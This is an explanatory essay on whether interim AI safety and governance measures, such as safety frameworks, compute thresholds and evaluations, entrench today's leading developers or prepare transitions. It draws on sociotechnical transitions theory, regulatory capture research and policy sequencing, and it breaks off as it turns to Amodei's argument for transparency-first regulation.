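# Do interim AI safety and governance measures entrench today's developers or enable real transitions?

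## How established industries absorb or give way to new technologies

Governments and AI companies govern the most capable AI systems largely through interim measures. These are rules, commitments or tests that their makers adopt provisionally because knowledge, law or institutions are not yet ready for lasting ones. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the usual reasoning. Anthropic expected industry, governments and academics to need months or years to agree on safety standards and thorough tests. In the meantime, it asked for "interim steps" under which the largest developers would publish their safety policies and summaries of their tests, while smaller developers would be exempt.

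Some people fear that interim AI safety and governance measures entrench incumbents, the firms that already lead an industry (here mainly the few companies that build the most capable models), while others hope the measures prepare a transition, or lasting change. A transition could change who builds the technology, what they build, or who decides the rules. These outcomes are easy to confuse, and one measure can advance one of them while blocking another. For example, if a government exempts small developers from a testing duty but lets large developers write the tests, new firms can enter more easily while the large firms keep their hold on the rules. If a public regulator takes over the tests instead, control of the rules changes, but the same companies go on building if only the richest can afford to pass.

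For about thirty years, researchers have studied how established industries in energy, transport and food absorb new technologies or give way to them. Much of the vocabulary for discussing whether interim AI measures entrench today's developers or enable real transitions comes from their work.

### Niches, regimes and the landscape

The field's main framework is the multi-level perspective, which sorts events into three levels. *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* (Wesche and Hendriks, 2026) traces it to Dutch research of the 1990s that combined evolutionary economics with the sociology of innovation.

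New technologies start in niches, which are protected spaces where a technology or practice develops before it can compete in the main market. The protection can come from a subsidy, a specialised use, or enthusiasts who put up with high prices and poor performance. *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* (Geels and Schot, 2007) gives the example of British mail steamers. In 1838 steamships cost more than sailing ships, but they were faster and kept to a timetable, so the government subsidised their use for carrying mail within the Empire.

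A sociotechnical regime is the set of rules, habits and institutions that hold an established technology and its industry in place. Geels and Schot include among these rules laws and standards, people's expectations of one another's roles, and the routines engineers use to look for solutions. Later researchers separated the regime from the physical system it governs. A power station, for example, is part of the system, while the 
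safety code, the engineer's rule of thumb and the utility's standing with the energy ministry are part of the regime.

The landscape is everything outside the industry that its members cannot influence in the short run. Some of it changes slowly, like demography or political ideology, and some of it arrives as a shock, like a war or a jump in the oil price. Landscape pressure affects the industry only when people inside or outside it notice the pressure and act on it.

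On this account, a transition needs events on all three levels to coincide. A niche technology improves and wins backers while outside pressure strains the regime, and that strain creates an opening for the technology. If the opening comes before the technology is ready, it may close with nothing changed.

### Why regimes hold

Lock-in is the state in which sunk costs, habits, rules and lobbying make an established path hard to leave, even for a better one. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as stronger than path dependence because past decisions put the alternatives effectively out of reach, rather than just making some later choices harder.

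Wesche and Hendriks describe three kinds of lock-in. Economic lock-in comes from money already spent on plants and infrastructure, from economies of scale, and from decades of small improvements that a newcomer has not had time to make. Social lock-in comes from mindsets that keep people from noticing developments outside their focus, from long relationships between firms, and from users who have arranged their lives around a product. Political lock-in comes from regulations that favour incumbents and from lobbying to keep those regulations.

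Interim measures most directly affect political lock-in, because many of them are regulations or become regulations. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) links lock-in to hysteresis, the tendency of a system to stay in its new state after the original cause has gone. If this applies to rules, repealing a provisional rule will not by itself undo the compliance departments, contracts and habits that grew up around it.

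### Four phases, from sail to steam

The multi-level perspective divides a transition into phases of experimentation, stabilisation, diffusion and institutionalisation. Geels and Schot describe the British change from sailing ships to steamships as passing through all four.

In the experimentation phase, outsiders try out a new technology at the edge of the industry. Steam engines were used on inland waterways and in harbour tugs that hauled large sailing ships. In the stabilisation phase, the technology gains a small market that provides reliable income, and designs begin to converge. The mail subsidy provided this income for steamships and supported a community of builders who learned to work with engines and iron.

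During diffusion, a new technology competes directly with the old one. The Irish famine and the revolutions of 1848 sent many emigrants across the Atlantic, which enlarged the passenger market just as screw propellers, iron hulls and more efficient engines were improving steamships. The Suez Canal then opened in 1869, and sailing ships, which could not use it, still had to go round Africa. Their builders responded with more masts, more sail and larger hulls, but failed to shift to iron and steam, and steamships replaced sailing ships between 1870 and 1890. During the institutionalisation that followed, ports grew to take bigger ships, shipyards converted to the new technology, and a worldwide coal supply network developed.

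### Four pathways

People tend to expect outsiders to win and incumbents to fail, as when steamships replaced sailing ships. Critics complained that the early theory described every transition this way. Geels and Schot responded with four pathways, which they derived by asking whether the niche technology is ready when outside pressure comes, and whether it competes with the established technology or can be added to it by incumbents. As rough signs of readiness, they proposed a settled design, powerful backers, improving price and performance with further improvement expected, and a combined market share above 5%.

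They also described how a regime reproduces itself when there is no outside pressure. Firms still compete, take each other over and bring out better products, sometimes rapidly, but they do so under the same rules and in predictable directions. A new company at the top of the AI rankings therefore doesn't prove that a transition has happened, at least in what the industry builds or who decides its rules.

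*Substitution* is the steamship pattern. Strong pressure arrives when a competing technology is ready, and the incumbents often fall with their product.

In a *transformation*, incumbents change direction themselves, under moderate pressure and when no niche technology is ready. In the 1850s, hygienist doctors in Dutch cities found that infectious disease was associated with overflowing cesspools and filthy canals. City governments played down the problem and dredged a few canals. As industrial slums grew and Pasteur's work explained how infection spread, several cities introduced half-measures, such as collecting excrement in barrels in the hope of selling it as fertiliser. These were too small in scale to solve the problem. The Hague built sewers in 1893 and Amsterdam in 1914. The same city governments remained in charge throughout, but their goals and their idea of what a city owed its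 residents had changed.

In *reconfiguration*, incumbents adopt a new technology to fix a local problem and end up rebuilding around it. American factories first used electricity for lighting and for fans to clear dust. Then manufacturers put electric motors on individual machines, and the motors' share of industrial power rose from 5% in 1899 to 25% in 1909. Machines no longer had to stand along a shaft driven by a steam engine, so engineers could arrange them in the order of the work. Ford's assembly line of 1913 depended on this arrangement.

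*De-alignment and re-alignment* requires a large, sudden pressure and no ready replacement. Incumbents lose faith, several new technologies compete for years, and one of them becomes the core of a new regime. Geels and Schot's example is the end of horse transport in American cities. In 1900 Americans bought 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 gasoline cars. Five years later they bought 18,699 gasoline cars, and the Model T settled the design in 1908. Geels and Schot admit that the case does not quite fit, because electric trams took over urban transport before cars displaced them.

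According to Wesche and Hendriks, researchers increasingly regard substitution as the exception. Geels and Schot write that slowly mounting pressure can push an industry along several pathways in turn. Incumbents may first adjust, then add new components, and face replacement only if the problems get worse. This makes it hard to tell whether an early concession will lead to replacement or help prevent it. In hindsight, the Dutch barrels look like a step towards sewers, but in the 1870s they could as easily have looked like a way to avoid them.

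### What incumbents take from a niche

Niches can change an established industry without replacing it. Wesche and Hendriks credit Smith (2007) with the term "translation" for the process in which the industry selectively adopts elements of a niche. Organic food is the standard example. Green activists developed it on the fringe of farming, and in the 1990s supermarkets adopted some of their lessons and practices. Because adoption is selective, a supermarket can stock organic carrots without making the other changes to food that the activists wanted.

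Smith and Raven (2012) distinguish two ways a niche product or practice can spread. In fit-and-conform, it adapts to the existing rules and market. In stretch-and-transform, its advocates change the rules and the market, as when German law required utilities to buy renewable electricity. Fit-and-conform is easier, but it does not change who decides the rules.

### Incumbents who change sides

Early transitions research portrayed incumbents as powerful firms, with sunk costs and lobbyists, that resisted new technologies. Later case studies found too many exceptions for this view to hold. Established firms moved into wind parks, electric vehicles, battery storage and light-emitting diodes, usually under pressure from policymakers, markets and civil society, and usually by hedging and diversifying first. After the diesel emissions scandal, for instance, Volkswagen announced stronger commitments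 to electric vehicles. Researchers call this incumbent reorientation. It changes what an industry builds but mostly leaves the same firms building it. Geels (2018), in *Disruption and low-carbon system transformation*, concludes that incumbents can delay or derail a transition but can also accelerate it, since they have money, engineers and organisation that newcomers lack.

The same behaviour can be read less charitably. Ford and Newell (2021), in *Regime resistance and accommodation*, argue that incumbents combine resistance with accommodation, and that the combination can keep a regime stable. By conceding one point, a firm protects the rest. Reorientation and accommodation look alike when they are announced, but the difference appears later in where the firm invests its capital and whether it could reverse the concession.

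Low-carbon transitions involve a trade-off between the speed and the depth of change. Wesche and Hendriks observe that the low-carbon innovations now spreading fast are mostly technologies that fit into existing systems, such as solar panels and electric cars. Car sharing, agroecology and whole-house retrofits, which require people to live or work differently, have stayed small. Technologies that fit into existing systems are less disruptive and suit incumbent firms, consumers and policymakers. There is a similar tension in how decisions are made. *Navigating tensions between rapid and just low-carbon transitions* (Newell, Geels and Sovacool, 2023) points out that wider participation may make decisions fairer but also slower.

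Geels warns against confusing the speed of a change with the size of its outcome, because many gradual steps can add up to a transformation, as they did when factories electrified. An interim measure that requires little of incumbents can therefore still lead to a transition if it sets off further changes. Whether it does depends on what the measure makes possible next.

### AI in these terms

*Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, by the European policy think tank cep, lists the incumbents OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the leading rivals in generative AI. cep found this market more competitive than it had expected, but it also found that Nvidia's dominance in chips had grown.

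*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies the theory to AI as a whole. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capability possible, and capability may or may not produce economic value. Expectations of that value then attract more finance. Herrera emphasises infrastructure most. Whoever controls computing power influences who can develop advanced models and who remains a customer, and these positions may become entrenched before slow-moving public institutions respond. The propositions are conceptual, and Herrera has not tested them. Herrera's "regime" also includes data centres and capital, so it is broader than the rules and habits that Wesche and Hendriks mean by the word.

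All three kinds of lock-in have plausible counterparts in AI. Data centres are very large sunk costs. On the social side, *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) describes the Transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind today's language models, as an organising model for research and development, the kind of shared assumption that can narrow what engineers look for. On the political side, *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act leaves much of the burden of proof to standards bodies in which vendors have influence. Timing also matters. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 remark that after the first commitments "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes".

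The niches are harder to pin down, and there are at least four candidates:

- **Open-weight developers** publish their models' trained parameters, so that others can download and run them. cep counts Meta's Llama and the Chinese DeepSeek models as viable alternatives to closed ones. Meta is hardly a fringe outfit, which is a reminder that a niche is a kind of practice and says nothing about the size of the firm.
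- **Smaller developers** often specialise in a field such as law or health care. S&P Global (2026) expects incumbents to buy up a number of mid-sized AI firms for their staff, which would be absorption in the most literal sense.
- **Other technical designs** include world models, which learn how physical scenes change, and models that go on learning while in use. S&P Global reports that Nvidia has published research on the latter, so part of this niche lives inside an incumbent.
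- **Independent auditors** test models or check whether companies keep their commitments. Theirs is a niche in governance, and its growth would mainly affect who decides the rules. An auditor who works by invitation and on the developer's terms follows fit-and-conform. A legal right of access for auditors would be stretch-and-transform.

Chatham House names several outside developments that could open the AI race to more competitors, including military demand, governments' desire for technology they control, and a possible valuation bubble.

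Safety frameworks are one of the three interim measures that matter most. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic, for example, promises to add security and deployment safeguards when its models reach certain capability thresholds.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply. Lawmakers use it as a stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts.

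An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Either the developer or an outsider can run one, and the result can determine which safeguards the model needs or whether the developer releases it.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes thresholds, licences and mandatory evaluations as gates that developers must pass before they may scale further, and says governance can steer development as well as slow it. In transition terms, a gate is part of the regime. Its effect on each of the three outcomes depends on who must pass it, what it measures and who decides whether they pass.

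### Where the theory is weak

The boundaries of a regime depend on how the analyst draws them. Geels and Schot report the objection that a switch from coal to gas is a regime shift if one studies the electricity regime at the level of a fuel, but a change of input if one studies the whole system. They reply that the analyst must first define the object of study, which is fair but leaves the analyst a lot of discretion. AI has the same problem. *The Transformer Paradigm* treats the Transformer as a new paradigm that arose within deep learning without a complete break from it, so a successor to the Transformer could count as a transition or as one more step in deep learning. Specifying exactly which outcome has changed reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The concept of the landscape is even less well defined. Geels concedes that researchers, himself included, often use it as a "garbage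 can concept" for both slow trends and sudden shocks.

A more serious problem is that the historical cases, which include steamships, sewers, assembly lines and cars, are all successes. Geels and Schot acknowledge that their examples describe successful transitions and that nothing guarantees a new regime. But a collection of successes cannot show how often a promising niche, or a provisional rule, failed. The theory helps identify mechanisms to look for, but it is a poor guide to how likely a transition is.

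The pathways describe patterns over more than fifty years, while Anthropic says that methods for evaluating AI go out of date within months. Faster change could weaken lock-in, because habits and rules have less time to settle. It could equally strengthen lock-in, if investors commit heavily to one design before any alternative has had its period of protection. The historical cases don't show which is more likely. Even recent low-carbon transitions move far more slowly than AI, although *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions* (Sovacool, Geels and colleagues, 2025) describes several of them as accelerating.

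Finally, most transitions researchers start from a goal. They favour solar panels over coal because solar emits less carbon, largely regardless of who owns the panels. AI governance has no similarly settled goal. An open-weight developer who displaces an incumbent changes who builds AI, but may also make dangerous uses harder to control, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A real transition in AI can therefore leave people less safe, and a measure that keeps an incumbent in place may serve its safety purpose for a while.

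## The argument that interim measures entrench today's developers

Critics of interim AI measures suspect that the measures would give incumbents lasting protection. Their argument has three steps. The leading developers know the most about the most capable models, so officials turn to them for advice and end up adopting the developers' own practices as rules. Obeying those rules costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so small companies fall behind. By the time anyone knows enough to write a better rule, the companies, auditors and officials who have built their work around the provisional one want to keep it.

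One of these steps can happen without the next. A company could write a rule that costs its rivals nothing, and a rule that hurts small firms could still lapse on schedule. People who make the argument also want different policies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm, and write very few rules for particular technologies.

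### Regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler proposed that industries generally acquire regulation and benefit from it. A government can do things for a company that the company can't do alone, such as keep out new competitors. Dickinson combines this with Mancur Olson's explanation of why companies tend to win contests over regulation. If a rule costs each citizen a few cents and earns one company millions, only the company has a reason to hire lobbyists.

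Regulatory capture has since come to mean, more broadly, that regulation serves the regulated industry, or part of it, rather than the public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term only when a policy goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. This excludes bad rules that officials came up with on their own, as well as lobbying that fails or leads to a good rule.

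On this definition, companies can capture a regulator by obtaining either weak or strict rules. Strict rules that only rich companies can meet would affect who builds AI, while weak rules that let companies judge their own safety would affect who decides the rules. Critics often treat these as one complaint, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

### Who supplies the expertise

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers, mostly in the United States. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

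| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or lending them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
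| Media capture | Influencing policymakers through the press | 7 |

Safety frameworks came up as an example of agenda-setting. Anthropic's published policy on scaling up models and the voluntary commitments companies made at the White House gave officials a ready-made template. According to one former congressional staffer, this could entrench a large developer. The developer may want the law to require what it already does, because it would then spend nothing extra while its competitors had to catch up.

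But most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought that AI companies weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't commercialised their products successfully. That reason is less convincing now. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

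Most interviewees also did not think companies had already captured US policy. The sample was small, and the counts show which channels experts considered important but don't measure how much any channel changed a rule.

Research since then has not closed that gap. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, most often attempts to shape the public narrative or to get around existing law. They regard the problem as an emergency. Under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, though, capture also requires that the mechanism produced a bad policy, which still has to be shown.

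*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies use their technical knowledge to swamp regulators through public comments. The team collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. If companies were swamping regulators, their comments should have contained more evidence than other people's comments of the same length, but they contained less. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The team found little support for the idea that comments alone allow industry to control what regulators know. The study can't rule out influence through private meetings and dinners, which leave no such record.

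In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that a company can use technology to reduce the burden of law, either by avoiding existing rules or by influencing future ones. They classify evaluations, open models and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developer intends) as ways to influence future rules.

Yew and Judge's best example is the word "nascent", which OpenAI applied to the science of measuring AI risk in 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the same idea in 2024, writing that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He was commenting on SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Yet the same companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support their voluntary promises. Yew and Judge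 describe a loop in which companies fund research to mature the science, the research makes the promises more credible, and binding law keeps being postponed.

They do not argue that the techniques fail to protect anyone. Immature measurement is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, whoever points it out. A fairer way to judge a company's motives would be to see whether it drops the objection once measurement improves.

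The history of lobbying supports the complaint about weak rules more than the complaint about strict ones. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a government persuaded to regulate in line with industry expertise, but it also reports that much of the technology industry fought SB 1047, which AI Now considered a narrow bill. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, although they have often used existing rules to their advantage.

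### Gomez and the charge of a cartel

On 13 September 2026 the Canadian AI developer Cohere published an essay by its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* Leading US developers had been asking for relief from competition law so that they could coordinate on safety. Gomez called this "a cartel by any other name". He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few Silicon Valley companies writing them for the whole world while also deciding how fast the technology advances. He offers two precedents, but both hold up only in part.

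In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. It recognised the ratings of three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Gomez writes that the SEC never published criteria for other agencies to qualify, that the agencies charged the issuers they rated, and that there were still only three recognised agencies 25 years later. The three then gave top ratings to securities built on subprime mortgages.

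The economist Lawrence White confirms most of this in a 2010 history of the agencies in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He adds that the SEC let in only four more agencies during those 25 years, and that mergers brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. The ratings were as bad as Gomez suggests. The federal commission that investigated the financial crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

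It is less clear that keeping out rivals caused the bad ratings. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P, the two incumbents' ratings became more generous and predicted default less well. When issuers pay for ratings, a new agency gives them one more place to shop for a good one. The precedent is therefore a stronger warning about who pays evaluators than about how many evaluators there are. Yew and Judge also draw the comparison about payment.

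Gomez's other precedent is the European block exemption for motor vehicles, Regulation 123/85, which took effect in 1985. He says carmakers argued that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers had to control who could sell and service them. The regulation's text partly supports his account, citing cars' need for expert maintenance as a reason to let manufacturers work with selected dealers and repairers.

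But the exemption covered agreements between a carmaker and its own dealers, not agreements between rival carmakers such as Volkswagen and Renault, as in a cartel. It disadvantaged independent dealers and garages, while carmakers went on competing with each other. For AI, the closer parallel would be a developer that used safety as a reason to control who may adapt, resell or inspect its models.

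Commentators also disagree about whether the developers could hold a cartel together. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) suspects that the US companies would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from China, and that fear of AI gives them a convenient justification. Hoffman (2026) replies in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join such a group and that technology executives are too competitive to form one.

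Cohere has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells AI that customers can run on their own systems, and its customers include banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. In June 2026, *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice* (Gomez, 2026) presented the choice as sovereign AI or "digital serfdom", and *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reported a similar warning from Gomez. A government that fears dependence on American developers is a likely Cohere customer. Wei and colleagues had already observed that companies sometimes make self-serving accusations of capture.

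None of this makes Gomez wrong, and the same goes for the companies he accuses. Whether a company gains from a rule is a separate question from whether the danger is real, and each needs its own evidence. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a common kind of political alliance as "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the first for money and the second on principle. In the late 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, came to support international limits on them. European competitors suspected that it hoped to profit from substitutes. Perhaps it did, but the chemicals were still destroying the ozone layer.

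### Karpf on letting the industry set its own pace

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down under shared commitments, with outside evaluators working inside each company. In response, Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he objects that the companies in the race would design the restraints, and that each of Amodei's proposals happens to benefit Anthropic and could be revised if it gets in Anthropic's way.

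Karpf's most detailed objection concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers pay them as well as Anthropic pays its engineers, the evaluators have a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf expects the result to look like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse in 2001.

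That comparison supports Karpf's argument a little less than Karpf suggests, because US law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work, and no public body regularly inspected its audits. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting such side work and creating an inspector of auditors. Karpf is right about the financial incentives, but the Enron case suggests that a law requiring AI developers to use evaluators would not be enough if the developers still chose and paid them.

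### Compliance as a fixed cost

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this "raising rivals' costs" in a 1983 paper. Oliver Williamson had argued in 1968 that large, mechanised American coal mines could benefit from high industry-wide wages, because small mines used more labour per ton and their costs would rise more.

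Safety testing could have a similar effect because much of its cost is fixed, so the cost per unit falls as sales grow. Suppose a testing programme costs any developer $20 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion spends 0.2% of it on the programme, while one with revenue of $100 million spends 20%. The large company gains overall if weaker competition raises its annual profits by more than $20 million, a small amount for a company that size.

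But fixed costs work differently from wages. Higher wages make each extra ton of coal more expensive to produce, so small mines must raise their prices, and large mines can then raise theirs too. A fixed testing bill doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so a rival that can afford the bill has no new reason to charge more. The incumbent gains mainly if some rivals leave or never enter, so exit and entry are the things to measure.

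The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative share.

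By the end of 2018, however, the overall number of vendors and level of concentration had returned to roughly where they started. The change persisted only in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a larger effect on apps leaving the market. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave. Launches of new apps fell by half. The estimate of exits depends heavily on timing, because the law affected much of the store at once and left no clean comparison group of unaffected apps. Counting apps also gives an abandoned app the same weight as a popular one. The fall in launches is harder to dismiss, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become valuable.

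The GDPR comparison may not fully carry over to frontier AI. The GDPR applies to tiny app makers as well as to Google, while many proposed AI rules, including Anthropic's transparency proposal, exempt small developers. Under such rules, compliance costs would fall on a middle-sized challenger just as it grows large enough to lose the exemption.

The cost of complying with safety rules may be small compared with the other costs of entry. One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one or a few producers can supply everyone more cheaply than many could. Training a leading model costs a great deal and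 serving another customer costs little, while chips, data and skilled staff are scarce. If they are right, the incumbents would probably pull ahead even without safety rules, and a rise in concentration after a new rule wouldn't show that the rule had caused it.

### Why a provisional rule may stay

A rule can outlive its purpose because changing it is hard. Dickinson uses "ossification" to describe how procedural demands and legal risk make agencies reluctant to revise their rules. He warns that early regulation may lock in early designs and protect incumbents, because regulators must write answers into rules while the questions are still open.

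A rule also creates a group of people who would lose from its repeal. In 1975 the economist Gordon Tullock called this the transitional gains trap. New York capped the number of taxi licences in 1937, and their price eventually passed $1 million. A driver who had paid that price earned no special profit from the cap, since the previous owner had already collected it through the sale, but abolishing the cap would have ruined the driver. AI rules could produce similar defenders among companies that have paid for compliance and auditors who sell it. Officials who write the rules may also defend them, because their expertise is worth more while the rules remain in force. One expert told Wei and colleagues that whoever writes the first AI rules will be "highly sought after" by industry.

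Gomez's precedents are better evidence for this step than for his charge of a cartel. The SEC first recognised the rating agencies for a single capital rule. Over the following decades, US regulators used the recognised agencies' ratings in other financial rules, including those for money market funds. Congress created a formal way for new agencies to gain recognition only in 2006, and in 2010, after the financial crisis, it ordered regulators to remove their reliance on ratings. The European car exemption was set from the start to expire in 1995. The European Commission replaced it that year and again in 2002 and 2010, and a version covering repairs and spare parts now runs until 2028.

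Yet the expiry dates did some good. Each one forced the Commission to decide again, and it used the 2002 decision to loosen carmakers' control over repairs and give independent garages better access to technical information. The SEC's designation had no expiry date and changed only after a corporate scandal and then a financial crisis.

At least one provisional AI rule was removed with little trouble. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. This counts against the claim that interim measures always persist, but the order lasted less than fifteen months, so few companies had time to build a business around it.

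## The arguments that interim measures open the way to change, or matter little

Some people who doubt that interim measures entrench incumbents think these measures lead to stronger ones, because they produce the evidence, trained people and political support that a stronger law needs. Others think that capital, chips and the digital markets around AI decide which companies lead, so safety measures make little difference either way.

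### How a weak rule can prepare a strong one

Policy feedback is the effect a policy has on later politics. A state pension, for example, creates a large group of voters who will punish a government that cuts it. Climate researchers used this idea to develop a theory of sequencing. If a government can't pass the law it needs, it can sometimes pass a weaker one that makes the stronger law possible later.

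*Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) describes climate change as a problem with four unusual features. Time is running out, the people trying to solve the problem are also causing it, no central authority can manage it, and governments keep postponing the costs. AI shares at least two of these features, since some developers warn about the danger while building the models, and no authority governs all developers.

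Levin and colleagues argue that a single sweeping law usually fails under these conditions, either because it never gets enough support or because the shock of complying with it derails it after it passes. They prefer measures that start small, are hard to reverse, and gain supporters and coverage over time. They compare this to a smoker who pays someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, because she knows she won't trust herself by then.

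Sequencing therefore depends on rules being hard to remove, which is also what worries critics of interim measures. The habits, jobs and interests that preserve bad rules can also protect a good one while its supporters work on the next.

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues describe the mechanism more exactly in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017) and develop it further in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). They list four kinds of barrier to strict climate policy: high costs, groups that profit from the status quo, agencies that lack skills or public trust, and other jurisdictions that undercut the policy by doing less. At any given time, the most restrictive barrier limits how strict a policy can be.

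Suppose that on a strictness scale of 0 to 10, costs would allow a 6, the agencies' skills a 4, and politics a 2. The government can then only pass a policy of strictness 2. If that policy wins enough supporters to raise the political limit to 5, the next policy can reach 4, where the agencies' skills become the limit. Training more officials at the start would not have made the first policy any stricter.

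In climate policy, early measures often supported clean technology. According to *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017), this support created industries with an interest in cutting emissions and made the technology cheaper. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* calls the result a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. A growing clean energy industry lobbies for stronger climate policy, which helps the industry grow further.

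Interim AI measures could make later regulation easier. Incident reports would give lawmakers data, and testing programmes would train officials. Auditors would have a business reason to support mandatory audits. A developer that already meets a standard might want the government to impose it on everyone else, although critics see this as entrenchment.

The new industry is the weakest part of the comparison. Solar companies can take customers from coal companies, but AI auditors don't replace AI developers and often depend on them for access or fees. Auditors would probably lobby for more audits, but they have less reason to lobby for audits that a large client might fail.

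The evidence that policy sequences exist is fairly good. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) found a consistent pattern of sequences leading to carbon pricing across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. *Starting low, reaching high?* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle) found sequencing in European Union climate rules, both within single policies and from one policy to the next. It suggests that governments can make tightening easier by controlling costs, compensating reluctant groups and encouraging learning.

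But an earlier policy doesn't necessarily cause the one that follows. Growing public concern about the climate could produce a subsidy in one decade and a carbon price in the next, even if the subsidy didn't help at all. Pahle and colleagues say that a proper sequencing argument has to identify a barrier, show how the earlier policy lowered it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result, which they admit is very hard to do. A carbon price also isn't always a strict policy. In 2016, pricing schemes covered about 13% of global emissions, generally at prices too low to qualify.

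Pahle and colleagues warn that a sequence of policies can also go wrong if a first policy, adopted despite known flaws, creates a "bad" lock-in that prevents the stronger one. They recommend monitoring so that governments can notice this and change course. Meckling and colleagues add that companies may receive more public money than the policy needed to give them.

### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei has made the most detailed sequencing argument for AI. He runs Anthropic, a leading developer, so he has a financial interest in which rules pass and how they affect his competitors.

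In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he argued, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless duties while missing the real dangers. If developers had to disclose their tests and incidents, lawmakers could later use that evidence to write better rules.

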